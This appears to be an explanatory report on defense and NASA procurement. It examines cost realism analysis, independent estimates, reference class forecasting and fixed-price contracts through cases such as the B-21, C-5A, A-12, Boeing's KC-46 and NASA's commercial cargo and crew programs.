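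Evaluators also work from data that the bidders have not certified as accurate, because the regulation bars officials from demanding certified cost data when price competition is adequate. Some buyers respond by making bidders prove their figures. One invitation to bid, quoted in a GAO protest decision, put the "burden of cost credibility" on the bidder and required supporting data for every part of the cost.

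Officials may run the same analysis on some fixed-price bids, but they are not allowed to adjust the price. If X offers a fixed price of 700 and the work costs 1,000, the buyer still owes 700, so adding 300 would penalize X for a cost it has agreed to bear. The buyer needs to know whether X can absorb the loss and finish the job. Officials can therefore treat the shortfall as a performance risk or as a reason to doubt that the firm is fit for the contract. Separate rules cover rejecting a bid simply because it is too low. The argument against adjusting the price is less convincing when X can recover part of the 300 through change orders, because the buyer then pays a cost that it had to ignore when it compared the bids.

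### Two low bids for the B-21 bomber

In the competition for the B-21 bomber, both bids looked too low. In 2014, Northrop Grumman and a team of Boeing and Lockheed Martin offered to develop the aircraft under a contract that repaid their costs, and quoted prices for the first 21 production aircraft. Northrop won in October 2015. Boeing protested to the GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal awards, and the GAO denied the protest (*The Boeing Company*, 2016).

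The Air Force found both development estimates far below the government's own. Even after eight rounds of talks with the Air Force, neither bidder could give realistic figures for most cost categories, according to Defense News (2016). Northrop raised its estimate during the talks, but Boeing did not. The official who chose the winner wrote that both offers reflected "aggressive attempts to achieve the lowest evaluated price", as Tirpak (2017) reports in *Aperture*.

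The Air Force kept both bidders in the competition and adjusted their costs. AIN's *GAO* (2016), a report in the aviation press, describes how the Air Force then compared the offers. The cheaper offer won if both designs were technically acceptable and the other offer's total evaluated price was more than 3 percent higher. A smaller gap would have led to a second comparison, which counted all of the production price but only part of the probable development cost. Boeing's total was more than 3 percent higher, so the Air Force did not need the second comparison.

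Boeing argued that the Air Force had been too easy on Northrop and too hard on Boeing. It said Northrop planned to use too many low-skilled workers at unrealistically low wage rates, which would increase the technical risks. The GAO replied that the Air Force had already raised its estimate of Northrop's labor costs for this reason and did not have to count the problem again as a technical risk, according to FlightGlobal.

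Boeing also complained that the Air Force had rejected its evidence of savings and relied on the costs of past programs. In a statement reported by 24/7 Wall St. (2016), the losing team said the evaluation had failed to reward plans to break the historical rise in weapons costs. Tirpak believes the plans involved a Boeing manufacturing process called Black Diamond. The GAO found nothing wrong with using past costs as a check, since the Air Force had told bidders it would do so. It added that Northrop would still have won on the second comparison even if the Air Force had corrected the alleged error.

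Northrop's advantage came partly from lower labor rates and much lower production prices. Its chief executive told Inside Defense that it had also cut overhead and changed its pension program. But Northrop had offered to pay some of the development cost itself. That lowers the probable cost to the buyer without making the work cheaper, and a firm might do it for the same reason others buy in, to win the production orders. Cost realism analysis does not prevent this kind of low bid, but it makes the firm state its contribution openly.

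The GAO decided that the evaluation was reasonable and followed the announced rules, but it did not decide whether the Air Force's cost estimate was right. Lieutenant General Arnold Bunch said the Air Force had set aside the amount in an independent estimate instead of the value of the winning contract, according to FlightGlobal.

### How accurate independent estimates have been

American law requires a cost estimate for major weapons from people who do not answer to the military service that wants them. The Defense Department set up a group to review the services' estimates in 1972, and Congress made independent estimates compulsory in 1983. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 gave the job to a new office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE). CAPE only advises the officials who set a program's budget, and they may have their own reasons to prefer a lower figure.

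In *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (2005), McNicol, Tyson and colleagues made what they believed was the first direct test of these estimates. Of the 63 weapons they began with, which had entered full development between 1985 and 1998, they could find the estimates and other necessary records for only 25. They called an estimate acceptable if it was within 25 percent of the actual procurement cost, after adjusting for inflation, quantity and features added later.

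| Source of estimate | Too low | Acceptable | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military service | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| Independent estimators | 4 | 18 | 3 |

The independent estimates did better, but these ratings are generous. Only ten of the 18 acceptable ratings rest on the cost figures alone. In four more cases, costs grew by over 25 percent, but the researchers attributed the growth to something other than the estimate. In the last four, they could not calculate the relevant cost growth, so they judged the estimates by whether the independent estimators had correctly identified a major flaw in the service's figure.

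Disagreement between the two estimates was a useful warning. The independent figure was more than 10 percent higher for eight weapons, and the service's estimate proved too low for six of them. The department funded only one of the eight entirely at the independent figure, which was nearly double the service's. Critics call such funding a self-fulfilling prophecy, because managers will find ways to spend a larger budget. That program still overran by 20 to 25 percent after the adjustments, so its budget showed no sign of being too generous, but one program is not enough to settle the question.

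Cost growth also fell after independent estimating began. Procurement costs rose by an average of 30 percent on 15 programs approved in fiscal years 1970 to 1973, and by 16 percent on those approved over the next decade. The share of programs with growth of at least 30 percent halved to about 20 percent, but rose back to 38 percent for those approved from 1993 to 1997. McNicol and colleagues say the department was less strict about realistic costing in those years, which suggests the estimates help only when officials insist on using them.

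CAPE's own record looks much better. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023) reports median cost growth of 27 percent on programs approved in the ten years before the 2009 act and 3 percent on those approved in the ten years after. However, the newer programs had had less time for their costs to grow, and a median does not reflect the size of the largest overruns. In 2023 the GAO attributed $50 billion of projected cost increases to 14 of the 35 major programs it selected, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

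The department also reports that the median gap between CAPE's estimates and the services' shrank from 6.9 to 2.1 percent. The department believes the services have become more realistic, but the gap would also shrink if CAPE's estimators became more accommodating. Agreement between the estimates also does not prove that they are accurate, since in the earlier study they roughly agreed on 17 weapons, and costs still grew by more than 25 percent on six of them.

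### Forecasting from similar past projects

An estimator who adds up the parts of a project will leave out problems nobody has thought of. Reference class forecasting avoids this by starting from what happened to similar projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, describes three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects large enough to be informative but similar enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of their overruns, and decides where the new project belongs in that distribution. The buyer then adds an uplift, a percentage that depends on how much risk of an overrun it will accept.

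Suppose a city's engineers estimate that a tram line will cost 200 million. Ten comparable lines had these overruns, in percent:

−5, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 55, 80, 120

A 20 percent uplift would have covered the overruns on five of the ten projects, so a city that accepts an even chance of an overrun budgets 240 million. A 55 percent uplift would have covered eight, so a city that accepts only a one-in-five chance budgets 310 million. Ten projects are too few for much precision, and adding another with a very large overrun would change the second figure considerably.

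The method works better for setting a budget than for choosing between bidders. If the buyer adds 40 percent to both bids in the first example, X's becomes 980 and Y's 1,120, so X still wins. To change the ranking, the buyer needs information about each bidder's plan or record. Uplifts can change the choice between different kinds of project, such as a railway and a road, if one kind usually overruns more.

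### Britain's experience with uplifts

Britain's Treasury made the method compulsory in 2003 for its projects above £40 million, and the threshold for the Department for Transport was £5 million. The Treasury acted after the engineering firm Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large public projects and found an average overrun of 38 percent.

Park compared that figure with the results of 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5 percent, and 62 percent finished within a budget that was meant to have a 50 percent chance of being enough. Individual forecasts were still poor, with results ranging from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over.

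Much of the improvement may reflect larger budgets, because Park measured overruns against a budget that already included contingency money. Suppose a project estimated at 100 ends up costing 138. If the government adds an uplift of 30 at the start and the project still costs 138, the recorded overrun falls from 38 percent to 6, but taxpayers pay the same. The smaller overrun is therefore not evidence that the method makes projects cheaper. The uplift is still useful, because the government knows sooner what it is committing itself to and may decide not to build.

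The two British groups also differ. The earlier review covered various kinds of public project, while Park's covered only transport, left out canceled projects and measured cost growth only after full design. Park therefore added a comparison with 68 American transport projects, whose sponsors used computer simulations of risk instead. Only 53 percent of these stayed within budgets meant to be enough 70 percent of the time. After Park adjusted the British budgets to the same 70 percent standard, the average British project cost 5 percent less than its budget and the average American one 8 percent more. This is better evidence for the method, although the two countries differ in many other ways and the gap was less certain for roads alone.

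Reference class forecasting also proved inaccurate for the Signalling Programme, a large public project examined in Themsen's *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*.

### How sponsors and bidders can defeat the check

An uplift can raise costs if people treat it as money to spend. If the project budgeted at 130 costs 145 because its managers were less careful, the recorded overrun is only 12 percent. Contractors who learn the larger budget may also bid up to it, as British defense firms did. A buyer can reduce both risks by holding the uplift outside the project and releasing it only for a documented need.

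Sponsors can also choose past projects that make the comparison more favorable. If the tram's promoters persuade the city that the two worst lines were exceptional, an uplift of 40 percent covers seven of the remaining eight, and the cautious budget falls from 310 million to 280 million. A promoter who cannot change which projects are compared can lower the original estimate instead. If the estimate is 155 million rather than 200 million, the budget is only about 240 million even after a 55 percent uplift.

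The two people most closely associated with the method disagreed about how well it would work against this behavior. Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought it into infrastructure planning, wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political and economic interests were the main cause of bad forecasts. Daniel Kahneman, whose psychological research it grew out of, told Park in 2015 that it could reduce deliberate bias too, provided independent agencies did the checking. The tram example supports Kahneman's condition. Someone other than the promoter has to choose the class and examine the original estimate.

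Independent estimators can also come under pressure without being told what figure to produce. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, CAPE lost 15 percent of its civilian analysts between 2011 and 2021 while its workload grew, and cuts to its data collection put the quality of estimates at risk. CAPE has an interest in saying so, but an office with fewer analysts and older data will find it harder to prove that a service's figure is too low.

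Finally, the buyer may know less than the bidders. If X really had found a way to do the work for 700, evaluators who relied on past projects would still put its cost at 1,000. The contract would go to Y, and the buyer would pay 200 more than necessary. Boeing said something similar had happened to it, but outsiders cannot tell whether the savings it claimed were real because it never built the bomber.

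Evaluators also make plain mistakes. In 2008 the GAO upheld a protest over an Air Force contract for tanker aircraft, partly because the Air Force improperly added engineering costs to one offer and based construction costs on a hypothetical plan instead of the bidders' own. These errors made the wrong bidder look cheapest. In a later Navy competition, the subject of GAO's *General Dynamics Advanced Information Systems, Inc*, a bidder won its protest because evaluators wrongly assumed it was counting on unpaid overtime and raised their estimate of its cost. Firms can challenge such errors through protests, but usually only after the buyer has chosen a winner.

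## Fixed-price development contracts from the C-5A to the KC-46

A buyer that cannot tell which cost estimate is right can try to make the contractor pay for overruns. The contractor should then stop bidding less than it expects to spend. The Pentagon has tried this with new weapons several times since the 1960s. Contractors lost billions of dollars, but other firms, and sometimes the same ones, bid low again.

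### How the incentive formula divides an overrun

The development contracts for the C-5A transport, the A-12 attack aircraft and the KC-46 tanker all used a fixed-price incentive formula. Under this formula, the buyer and the contractor share the cost of a moderate overrun, but the contractor alone pays for a large one.

Suppose the two sides agree on a target cost of 100, a target profit of 10 and a price ceiling of 125. The government bears 60 percent of any overrun and the contractor 40 percent. If the work costs C, then up to the ceiling:

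profit = 10 − 0.4 × (C − 100)

price = C + profit = 0.6 × C + 50

| Final cost | Government pays | Contractor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 104 | 14 |
| 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 110 | 116 | 6 |
| 125 | 125 | 0 |
| 150 | 125 | −25 |

When the cost reaches 125, the price reaches the ceiling and profit falls to zero. The contractor loses a dollar for every dollar of cost beyond that. With a ceiling of 120, the contractor would start to bear all further costs sooner, at a cost of about 117, while it still had a profit of about 3.

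Under the formula, a firm loses little by slightly understating its expected cost. If it expects to spend 110 and says so, it receives 121, which includes the same 10 percent profit. If it claims a target of 100 instead, it receives 116, only 5 less. A firm that expects to spend 150 but claims 100 receives 125 instead of 165. It may still accept that loss if it expects enough profit from later orders.

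### The C-5A and total package procurement

Robert Charles, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, wanted to keep bidders from counting on those later profits. His method, total package procurement, required firms to commit in one early competition to a price and performance guarantees for development and most of the production. The Air Force first used it in 1965 for the C-5A, then the largest aircraft it had ordered.

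Lockheed bid about $1.9 billion for the C-5A airframes, Douglas about $2.0 billion and Boeing about $2.3 billion. Air Force evaluators preferred Boeing's design, but Lockheed won on price. Its contract covered five test aircraft, a first production run of 53 and a second run of 57.

Lockheed had promised a price for C-5A aircraft that it had not finished designing and would not build for years. In November 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, a civilian cost specialist in the Air Force, told Congress that the program could overrun by about $2 billion. The Air Force later abolished his job. Lockheed blamed the overrun on wartime inflation and unexpected technical problems.

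The contract also contained a repricing clause. If the first run cost far more than its target, a formula raised the price of the second. The clause was meant to spare the contractor from ruin if its early estimate was badly wrong, but it also restored some of the chance to recover a low bid through later prices, which the single competition had taken away. If a clause of this kind simply carried forward a 50 percent overrun on the first run, the second run's target would rise from 100 to 150, and the contractor would lose money only on the first. Critics of the actual clause argued that, once the overrun was large enough, Lockheed could gain by spending more.

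The clause did not protect Lockheed from losses. In 1969 the Air Force cut the order to 81 aircraft, and it disagreed with Lockheed about whether it had already committed to the full second run. Lockheed told the Pentagon in 1970 that it could not keep several military programs going without more money. In 1971 the Pentagon agreed to limit Lockheed's loss on the C-5A to $200 million and reimburse the remaining costs, rather than enforce the contract. Congress separately guaranteed $250 million of loans to the company that year, mainly to save its TriStar airliner, and the guarantee passed the Senate by one vote.

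Lockheed paid for part of its low bid, but its loss was only about a tenth of the original price. The Air Force had expected to pay about $3.4 billion for 120 aircraft, including engines and other costs outside Lockheed's contract, but it got 81 for about $4.5 billion. The cost per aircraft nearly doubled, partly because development costs were spread over fewer aircraft.

Lockheed had also guaranteed a maximum weight and lightened the wings to meet it. The wings proved too weak to last the aircraft's planned life, and the Air Force spent more than $1 billion in the 1980s to replace them.

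### The A-12, which the Pentagon refused to rescue

In 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for its carriers, under a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion. Two years later the companies told the Navy that they could not finish for that amount or afford to absorb the difference, and they asked for new terms.

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney refused, and in January 1991 the Navy terminated the contract. It had paid the companies about $2.7 billion and had received no aircraft. The Navy blamed the contractors' failure to perform and demanded about $1.35 billion back, but it let them postpone repayment while they fought the decision in court.

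The contractors argued that the government had withheld what it already knew about building stealth aircraft. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the courts could not decide this claim without exposing military secrets, and it left each side with the money it already had. The parties settled the rest of the case in 2014, when General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, agreed to give the Navy $400 million in goods and credits.

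Cheney's refusal showed that the government would sometimes let a contract fail, which should have made later bidders more careful. However, the Navy recovered only about 15 percent of what it had paid, and only after 23 years. A buyer that urgently needs the weapon would find it hard to make the same choice.

### Boeing's tanker, trainer, presidential aircraft and drone

The Pentagon mostly avoided fixed-price development after these failures, but it returned to it around 2010. Ashton Carter, then its chief weapons buyer, recommended starting negotiations from an incentive contract that split overruns evenly between the government and the contractor and set the ceiling at 120 percent of the target cost. In 2011 Boeing won the contract for the KC-46, a refueling tanker derived from its 767 airliner.

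Boeing (2018) describes the development part of the KC-46 contract as a fixed-price incentive contract valued at $4.9 billion. As with the C-5A, the company also committed to production prices during the competition, with options for 13 yearly lots. By 2014 the government expected development to cost $5.9 billion. Company officials thought Boeing would have to contribute only about $200 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

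Boeing won three more fixed-price development contracts in 2018. The Air Force announced the T-7A trainer would cost up to $9.2 billion, less than half its own estimate of $19.7 billion. The White House said the price of the VC-25B, the next pair of presidential aircraft, was $1.4 billion below an earlier estimate. The third contract was for the MQ-25, a drone that refuels Navy aircraft in flight.

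The table gives the losses Boeing had recorded by mid-2026. The figures come mainly from its annual accounts (Boeing, 2026; Boeing's 2022 report) and its July 2026 results (Boeing, 2026).

| Program | Agreed price | Recorded losses |
|---|---|---|
| KC-46 tanker | $4.9 billion for development; about $32 billion with the production lots ordered by 2025 | At least $9.8 billion |
| T-7A trainer | $0.86 billion for development, plus priced production lots | At least $2.9 billion |
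| VC-25B presidential aircraft | About $4 billion | At least $2.7 billion |
| MQ-25 drone | $0.89 billion | At least $1.2 billion |

These are minimums because they leave out most of 2023. Defense News (2024) reported nearly $1.6 billion of charges that year on these four programs and Boeing's Starliner spacecraft. The worst year was 2024, when the five programs lost $5.0 billion. Recorded losses can include money that won't be spent for years, because a company must record the whole expected loss once it expects a contract to cost more than it will bring in.

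This accounting rule provides unusually good evidence about the MQ-25 bid. Boeing recorded a $291 million loss on the drone in the same quarter that it won the competition, so its price was roughly a quarter below what it already expected the work to cost. Boeing lost a combined $691 million on the drone and the trainer that quarter, which it described as an investment in the two programs. The Navy planned to buy dozens of the drones and the Air Force hundreds of the trainers.

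Boeing knowingly bid below cost on the drone, but the loss it recorded at the start was only about a quarter of its total losses by mid-2026. Boeing attributes the later losses to production costs and to design and software problems, so it seems to have underestimated the job even after allowing for a loss.

Boeing's bid for the KC-46 tanker looks more like sincere optimism than a deliberate underbid. The tanker was supposed to be "low risk", according to Defense One's *Boeing Losses on KC-46 Tanker Top $7B* (2023), and Boeing had built the 767 for decades. The priced options should also have discouraged a buy-in, because Boeing could not raise its price on the first 179 aircraft. It may still have valued the orders for other reasons, such as keeping its factory busy and shutting out a European rival.

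David Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, said in 2022 that the company probably should not have accepted the risks of the presidential aircraft contract.

### Why the totals for the tanker differ

On January 27, 2026, Boeing announced another $565 million loss on the KC-46. Reports put its total losses on the program at more than $7 billion (Breaking Defense, *Boeing runs up fresh $565M loss on KC-46 tanker*, 2026), roughly $8 billion (Defense One, *Boeing takes $565m hit on KC-46 tanker*, 2026), more than $8 billion (Defense News, 2026), and $9.55 billion (Everstine, *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge*, 2026).

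Adding up the losses year by year explains most of the difference. The total through 2020 comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine (2022), and the later amounts come from Boeing's accounts, except those for early 2023, which Defense One reported.

| Period | Loss recorded | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2020 | $5.04 billion | $5.04 billion |
| 2021 | $0.40 billion | $5.44 billion |
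| 2022 | $1.37 billion | $6.81 billion |
| First quarter of 2023 | $0.25 billion | $7.06 billion |
| 2024 | $2.00 billion | $9.06 billion |
| 2025 | $0.71 billion | $9.77 billion |

The total passed $7 billion in the spring of 2023, so the lowest figure was probably out of date. The $8 billion figures were out of date too, since losses in 2024 had already taken the total past $9 billion. Everstine's figure is much closer. Boeing's accounts show $714 million of losses for all of 2025, including $149 million of smaller losses before the fourth quarter. Everstine treated the January charge as the year's first, and leaving out the earlier losses would account for most of the remaining gap.

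An outdated figure is the more likely explanation here, because the number matches the spring 2023 total, but taxes could also make totals differ. DiMascio, in *KC-46A Tanker Charges Grow By Another $426 Million*, counted an earlier loss after tax, which gives a smaller number than the pre-tax figures in the table.

Breaking Defense also described the $7 billion as spending on the tanker's development. Much of the loss came from production, because Boeing had fixed those prices too. In 2025, for example, the main causes were higher manufacturing costs and engineering support for the production line. The total loss is about twice the price of the development contract but about 30 percent of the $32 billion that covers development and the lots ordered so far.

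### What the government gained and gave back

If the Air Force had agreed to reimburse Boeing's costs on the tanker, it might have had to pay most of that $9.8 billion. The fixed-price contract probably saved less than that, because under a cost-plus contract Boeing would have bid differently, and the Air Force might have canceled the program, cut the order or chosen a different design when costs rose.

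Boeing also failed to deliver working tankers on time. It was supposed to have 18 ready by August 2017 but delivered the first in January 2019. A contents page in GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* shows that the Air Force planned to use partly capable tankers to fill gaps in its fleet. It also lists total acquisition costs about $1 billion above the 2019 estimate, so the cost of the whole program rose even though Boeing's contract had a fixed price.

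The other three programs were also late. The Air Force expected the first new presidential aircraft in 2024, but Boeing now expects to deliver it in 2028. The MQ-25 made its first flight and received approval for production in the second quarter of 2026, nearly eight years after the award. The T-7A entered early production in the same quarter. A contractor that loses money every extra month has a strong reason to finish, but also a reason to limit the people and equipment it assigns to the job.

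Buyers changed some of the terms once the problems appeared. In 2024 the Navy added $657 million of work to the MQ-25 program under a cost-type contract, including two more test aircraft. That was nearly three-quarters of the current $890 million price of the program's fixed-price contract. In 2025 the Air Force ordered four more T-7A test aircraft built to the production standard, as part of a new plan for the program. Boeing also expected to agree in early 2026 on a new schedule and revised requirements for the presidential aircraft.

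The buyers received more aircraft or changed what they wanted, so these changes were not necessarily rescues. But they show how much can remain negotiable after a buyer signs a fixed-price contract.

The Air Force plans to buy up to 75 more KC-46 tankers from Boeing after the current contract, without a competition. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, told investors in January that the existing agreement had been "a bad contract for the last decade". He said Boeing would work out the full cost of the aircraft before price negotiations, which were due to begin in the fall of 2026, and would make sure it could earn money on the new order.

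A price that covers Boeing's current costs would not repay its past losses. Excluding development, the Air Force has agreed to pay about $160 million for each tanker ordered so far. To recover $9.8 billion from 75 aircraft, Boeing would have to charge about $130 million more for each one, on top of whatever increase it needs to break even. The Air Force is unlikely to accept that, and the rules on certified cost data prevent Boeing from hiding old losses in a new estimate. The new order therefore looks likely to stop further losses but not to recover all of the past ones. However, the original competition no longer limits the price, and the Air Force has already said it will buy from Boeing.

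### Comparing contract types

Fixed-price contracts seem to perform better in averages across many programs than in these cases. Hofbauer and colleagues found smaller overruns under fixed prices, as did Gray, but officials may have chosen those contracts for easier work.

Comparing average overruns by contract type can mislead if officials give fixed prices mostly to easy work. Suppose easy programs always overrun by 10 percent and hard ones by 50 percent, whatever contract they have. If 80 percent of fixed-price programs are easy but only 20 percent of cost-plus programs are, the average overruns will be 18 and 42 percent. Fixed-price contracts will appear to reduce overruns by 24 percentage points, even though the type of contract has no effect.

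The Defense Department concluded in a 2014 review of its own acquisition record that the choice between fixed-price and cost-plus mattered less than how the contract rewarded the contractor. Contracts that tied profit to measured costs by a formula performed better, whether they were fixed-price or cost-plus. This supports sharing overruns, but it has the same weakness as the other comparisons, because officials can agree on a meaningful target cost only when they already understand the work fairly well.

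Measured cost growth also depends on whose spending analysts count. In the first table, the work costs 150 and the government pays 125 against an expected price of 110. The overrun is about 14 percent if analysts count what the government pays and 50 percent if they count what the contractor spent against its target. Government records of fixed-price contracts can therefore show low cost growth even when the original bids were far too low.

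Contractors' profits and losses would be a better test of whether fixed prices lead them to bid honestly. If so, contractors should earn roughly a normal profit on such contracts on average. All four of Boeing's programs lost money, but they are well known because they went badly, and firms have little reason to publicize development contracts that earned more than expected. The four programs are enough to show that the threat of a loss does not reliably prevent low bids, but not to show how often it prevents them.

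### American policy in late 2026

The federal preference for fixed prices that took effect in July 2026 does not require a return to contracts like these, because its approval rule exempts the pre-production development of major weapons. Lockheed, the A-12 team and Boeing made their most expensive promises at that stage.

Contractors have become more selective too. Aviation Week's *Boeing* (2026) reported in October that Boeing's defense business was growing faster than expected, partly because its new programs had "the right contract types" and avoided the pitfalls of its current development work. Boeing may have learned from its losses to refuse a fixed price for uncertain work, as the remedy's supporters would want a firm to do when it knows it cannot predict the cost. A buyer that still insists on a fixed price may be left with the bidders who are most optimistic or most confident that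 they can renegotiate.

A fixed price is easier to justify for the next tankers, because Boeing has been building the aircraft for years and both sides know much more about what it costs. But the Air Force will have to negotiate that price without a rival bid.

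## NASA's milestone payments compared with cost-plus contracts

A fixed price for a whole development program leaves the buyer dependent on one contractor for years, as the Air Force now depends on Boeing for tankers. Since 2006 NASA has tried dividing the work into stages, paying a fixed sum for each and funding more than one company. It first did this to find a way to carry cargo to the International Space Station after it retired the Space Shuttle.

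### How the milestone model works

NASA first stated what it needed and left the design to the companies. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), a NASA history of the cargo program, lists four services that companies could offer: carrying cargo outside the cabin, carrying cargo inside it, bringing cargo back to Earth, and carrying crew. A company that wanted to use the station had to meet hundreds of safety and docking requirements, while NASA typically imposes many thousands of requirements on a complex spacecraft.

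NASA then chose two companies and agreed on a list of milestones with each. SpaceX's original list had 22, worth up to $278 million. A milestone could be a design review, a round of private fundraising or a demonstration flight, and each had a planned date and written success criteria. NASA paid only after the company met the criteria. If a milestone cost more than the company expected, the company paid the difference.

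NASA expected the companies to invest their own money too. If a company missed a milestone, NASA could give it more time or end the agreement, and ending it would cost NASA no more than the next payment. NASA could not end an agreement just because it had changed its mind, which reassured private investors.

NASA's cargo program differed from an ordinary fixed-price development contract, such as the Air Force's contract for the KC-46. The Air Force specified the aircraft, chose one company to build it and owns the planes it receives. NASA bought no vehicle and did not try to cover the full cost of developing one. The companies owned their spacecraft and could sell flights to other customers. Changes were also cheaper for NASA, which revised the station's docking requirements more than 70 times in the first four years without paying anything extra.

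However, the payments were fixed only for the milestones on the list. In December 2010 NASA added tests to reduce the risk of failure. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned* (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013) reports that SpaceX eventually completed 40 milestones for $396 million. That was 42 percent more than the original maximum.

Suppose a company expects a spacecraft to cost 140 but tells NASA it will cost 100, and NASA agrees to contribute 50. Under a cost-plus contract, NASA would pay the extra 40. Under the milestone agreement, NASA would still pay 50, and the company would have to contribute 90 instead of the 50 it promised. The company might accept this if it expected enough profit from later orders, so milestone payments do not remove the motive for a buy-in.

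A company can also ask for large payments for easy early stages, much as a builder overprices the items it expects to use most. If NASA paid 30 out of a total of 50 for design reviews that cost the company 10, the company could quit after the reviews with a profit of 20.

### The cargo program and Rocketplane Kistler

In August 2006 NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler from 21 applicants. Rocketplane had recently bought Kistler, a rocket company that had gone bankrupt in 2003 with more than $600 million of debt. Kistler had completed about three-quarters of its rocket's hardware. NASA was impressed by the technology but noted that the financial plan was weak.

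Rocketplane Kistler passed its first two technical milestones on schedule and raised its first $40 million a month late. NASA then agreed to combine the remaining fundraising milestones into one, for $500 million by May 2007. The company had raised only $300 million by July, after an extension, and its technical work began to slip. NASA ended the agreement that October, having paid $32 million of a possible $207 million, or about 15 percent. Four days later it opened a new competition, and in February 2008 it awarded $170 million to Orbital Sciences, an established rocket and satellite maker.

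Private investment could expose a low estimate, because investors who believe it lose their own money. But investors' refusal to fund Rocketplane Kistler is weak evidence that the company had understated its costs. The company said they refused mainly because NASA would not promise to buy any cargo flights, and the 2007 mortgage crisis also hurt its search for funding. Alan Lindenmoyer, who ran the program, concluded that NASA should not expect companies to raise money this way unless it was willing to commit to buying their services.

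A promise of later orders attracts investors, but it also gives companies a reason to bid low, as it does in weapons programs. Lindenmoyer reported that NASA agreed to pay significantly more for cargo flights than the companies had projected in their original proposals. New requirements may explain part of the increase, and the companies had learned more about their costs. But the original projections were not binding, so a company risked little by making them too low. Lindenmoyer thought NASA should ideally ask for prices after a successful demonstration, although it might then wait 18 to 24 months for its first regular flight.

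In December 2008, before either company had reached the International Space Station, NASA ordered 12 flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. SpaceX first reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital in September 2013. By 2011 NASA was telling Congress that it depended on both companies, and it had another $288 million to spend on their development. Hackler describes them as having become "too important to fail". NASA could no longer drop either company as easily as it had dropped Rocketplane Kistler.

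Both companies succeeded, and they paid for more than half of the development. SpaceX contributed $454 million and the government $396 million, while Orbital contributed $590 million and the government $425 million, which included spending on launch facilities in Virginia. Comparing only NASA's payments with the cost of a government-funded spacecraft would overstate the savings, because private investors paid much of the cost.

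### What Falcon 9 would have cost under a traditional contract

The most famous evidence for the milestone model is that SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about a tenth of what NASA's cost model predicted. Hackler puts the cost of developing and demonstrating the rocket at about $400 million. The predictions come from NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011), which describes two rounds of estimates.

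| Round | Assumed approach | Rockets included | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cost-plus, NASA's usual methods | 1 | $3.98 billion |
| First | Cost-plus, SpaceX's methods | 1 | $1.70 billion |
| Revised | Cost-plus | 2 | $1.38 billion |
| Revised | Fixed-price | 2 | $0.44 billion |

The tenfold saving relies on the $3.98 billion estimate, which NASA replaced after its staff visited SpaceX. They learned that the rocket reused more existing hardware than they had assumed, and that they had entered some of its weight under the wrong parts. After these corrections, the cost-plus estimate fell to $1.38 billion, about three and a half times what SpaceX spent, even though it now covered two rockets instead of one.

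Part of the remaining difference is $483 million for the contractor's fee, program support and contingency, which the revised cost-plus estimate includes and the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Without those items, the cost-plus estimate is about $900 million and the fixed-price estimate about $443 million. This twofold gap comes from the assumptions NASA entered into the model. NASA assumed stable requirements, an efficient team and no NASA oversight in the fixed-price case, and unstable requirements and a less efficient team in the cost-plus case. The model therefore shows how much these conditions affect the estimate, but it cannot show that a fixed-price contract brings about the conditions assumed for it.

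Falcon 9 had already flown in June 2010, before NASA ran the model, so the close match between $443 million and the actual cost does not count as a successful forecast either. NASA did not investigate in detail why SpaceX had spent so little. SpaceX credited its small workforce, its limited facilities and its practice of making parts itself. It estimated that every dollar it sent to a subcontractor really cost $3 to $5. Milestone payments reward such savings, but other companies with the same kind of contract have not achieved them.

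### Boeing and SpaceX under the same kind of contract

In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts to develop spacecraft and fly astronauts to the station. Boeing received $4.2 billion for its Starliner capsule and SpaceX $2.6 billion for Crew Dragon. Both companies agreed to have their vehicles ready by 2017. NASA again paid by milestone, but this time the same contracts also covered the flights, and NASA had to certify that each spacecraft was safe.

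Crew Dragon and Starliner are a better test than the Falcon 9 estimates because NASA hired two companies to do the same job. NASA certified Crew Dragon in 2020, three years late, and it had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026. NASA has still not certified Starliner. Crew Dragon had the lower price, so a buyer that treated a low price as a warning would have suspected the wrong company.

In 2016 Boeing asked for more than the fixed prices in its contract for its third to sixth missions, and NASA agreed to pay an extra $287.2 million, or $71.8 million per mission. In return, Boeing promised to build the spacecraft faster and to let NASA move the launch dates. NASA wanted this flexibility because it feared an 18-month gap in flights to the station, which Boeing's own delays would have partly caused.

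NASA's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, found in *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) that NASA could have cut the gap to three months by spacing out its planned flights. The office questioned $187 million of the extra payments: $144 million for speeding up two missions that would not have helped to fill the gap, and $43 million because NASA began paying for another mission a year earlier than necessary. NASA had not asked SpaceX for an alternative, although SpaceX could build its spacecraft in 24 months and Boeing needed 32.

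Several NASA officials said they had agreed to pay partly to keep Boeing in the program. Senior managers believed the company could not afford to continue at the original prices. NASA and Boeing both rejected the inspector general's criticism, according to *NASA IG Worries About Commercial Crew Schedule, Says NASA “Overpaid” Boeing* (2019). Boeing pointed out that it had given NASA additional flexibility, and the inspector general accepted that this had some value. Even so, a company that can get a higher price by threatening to leave takes less risk when it bids low.

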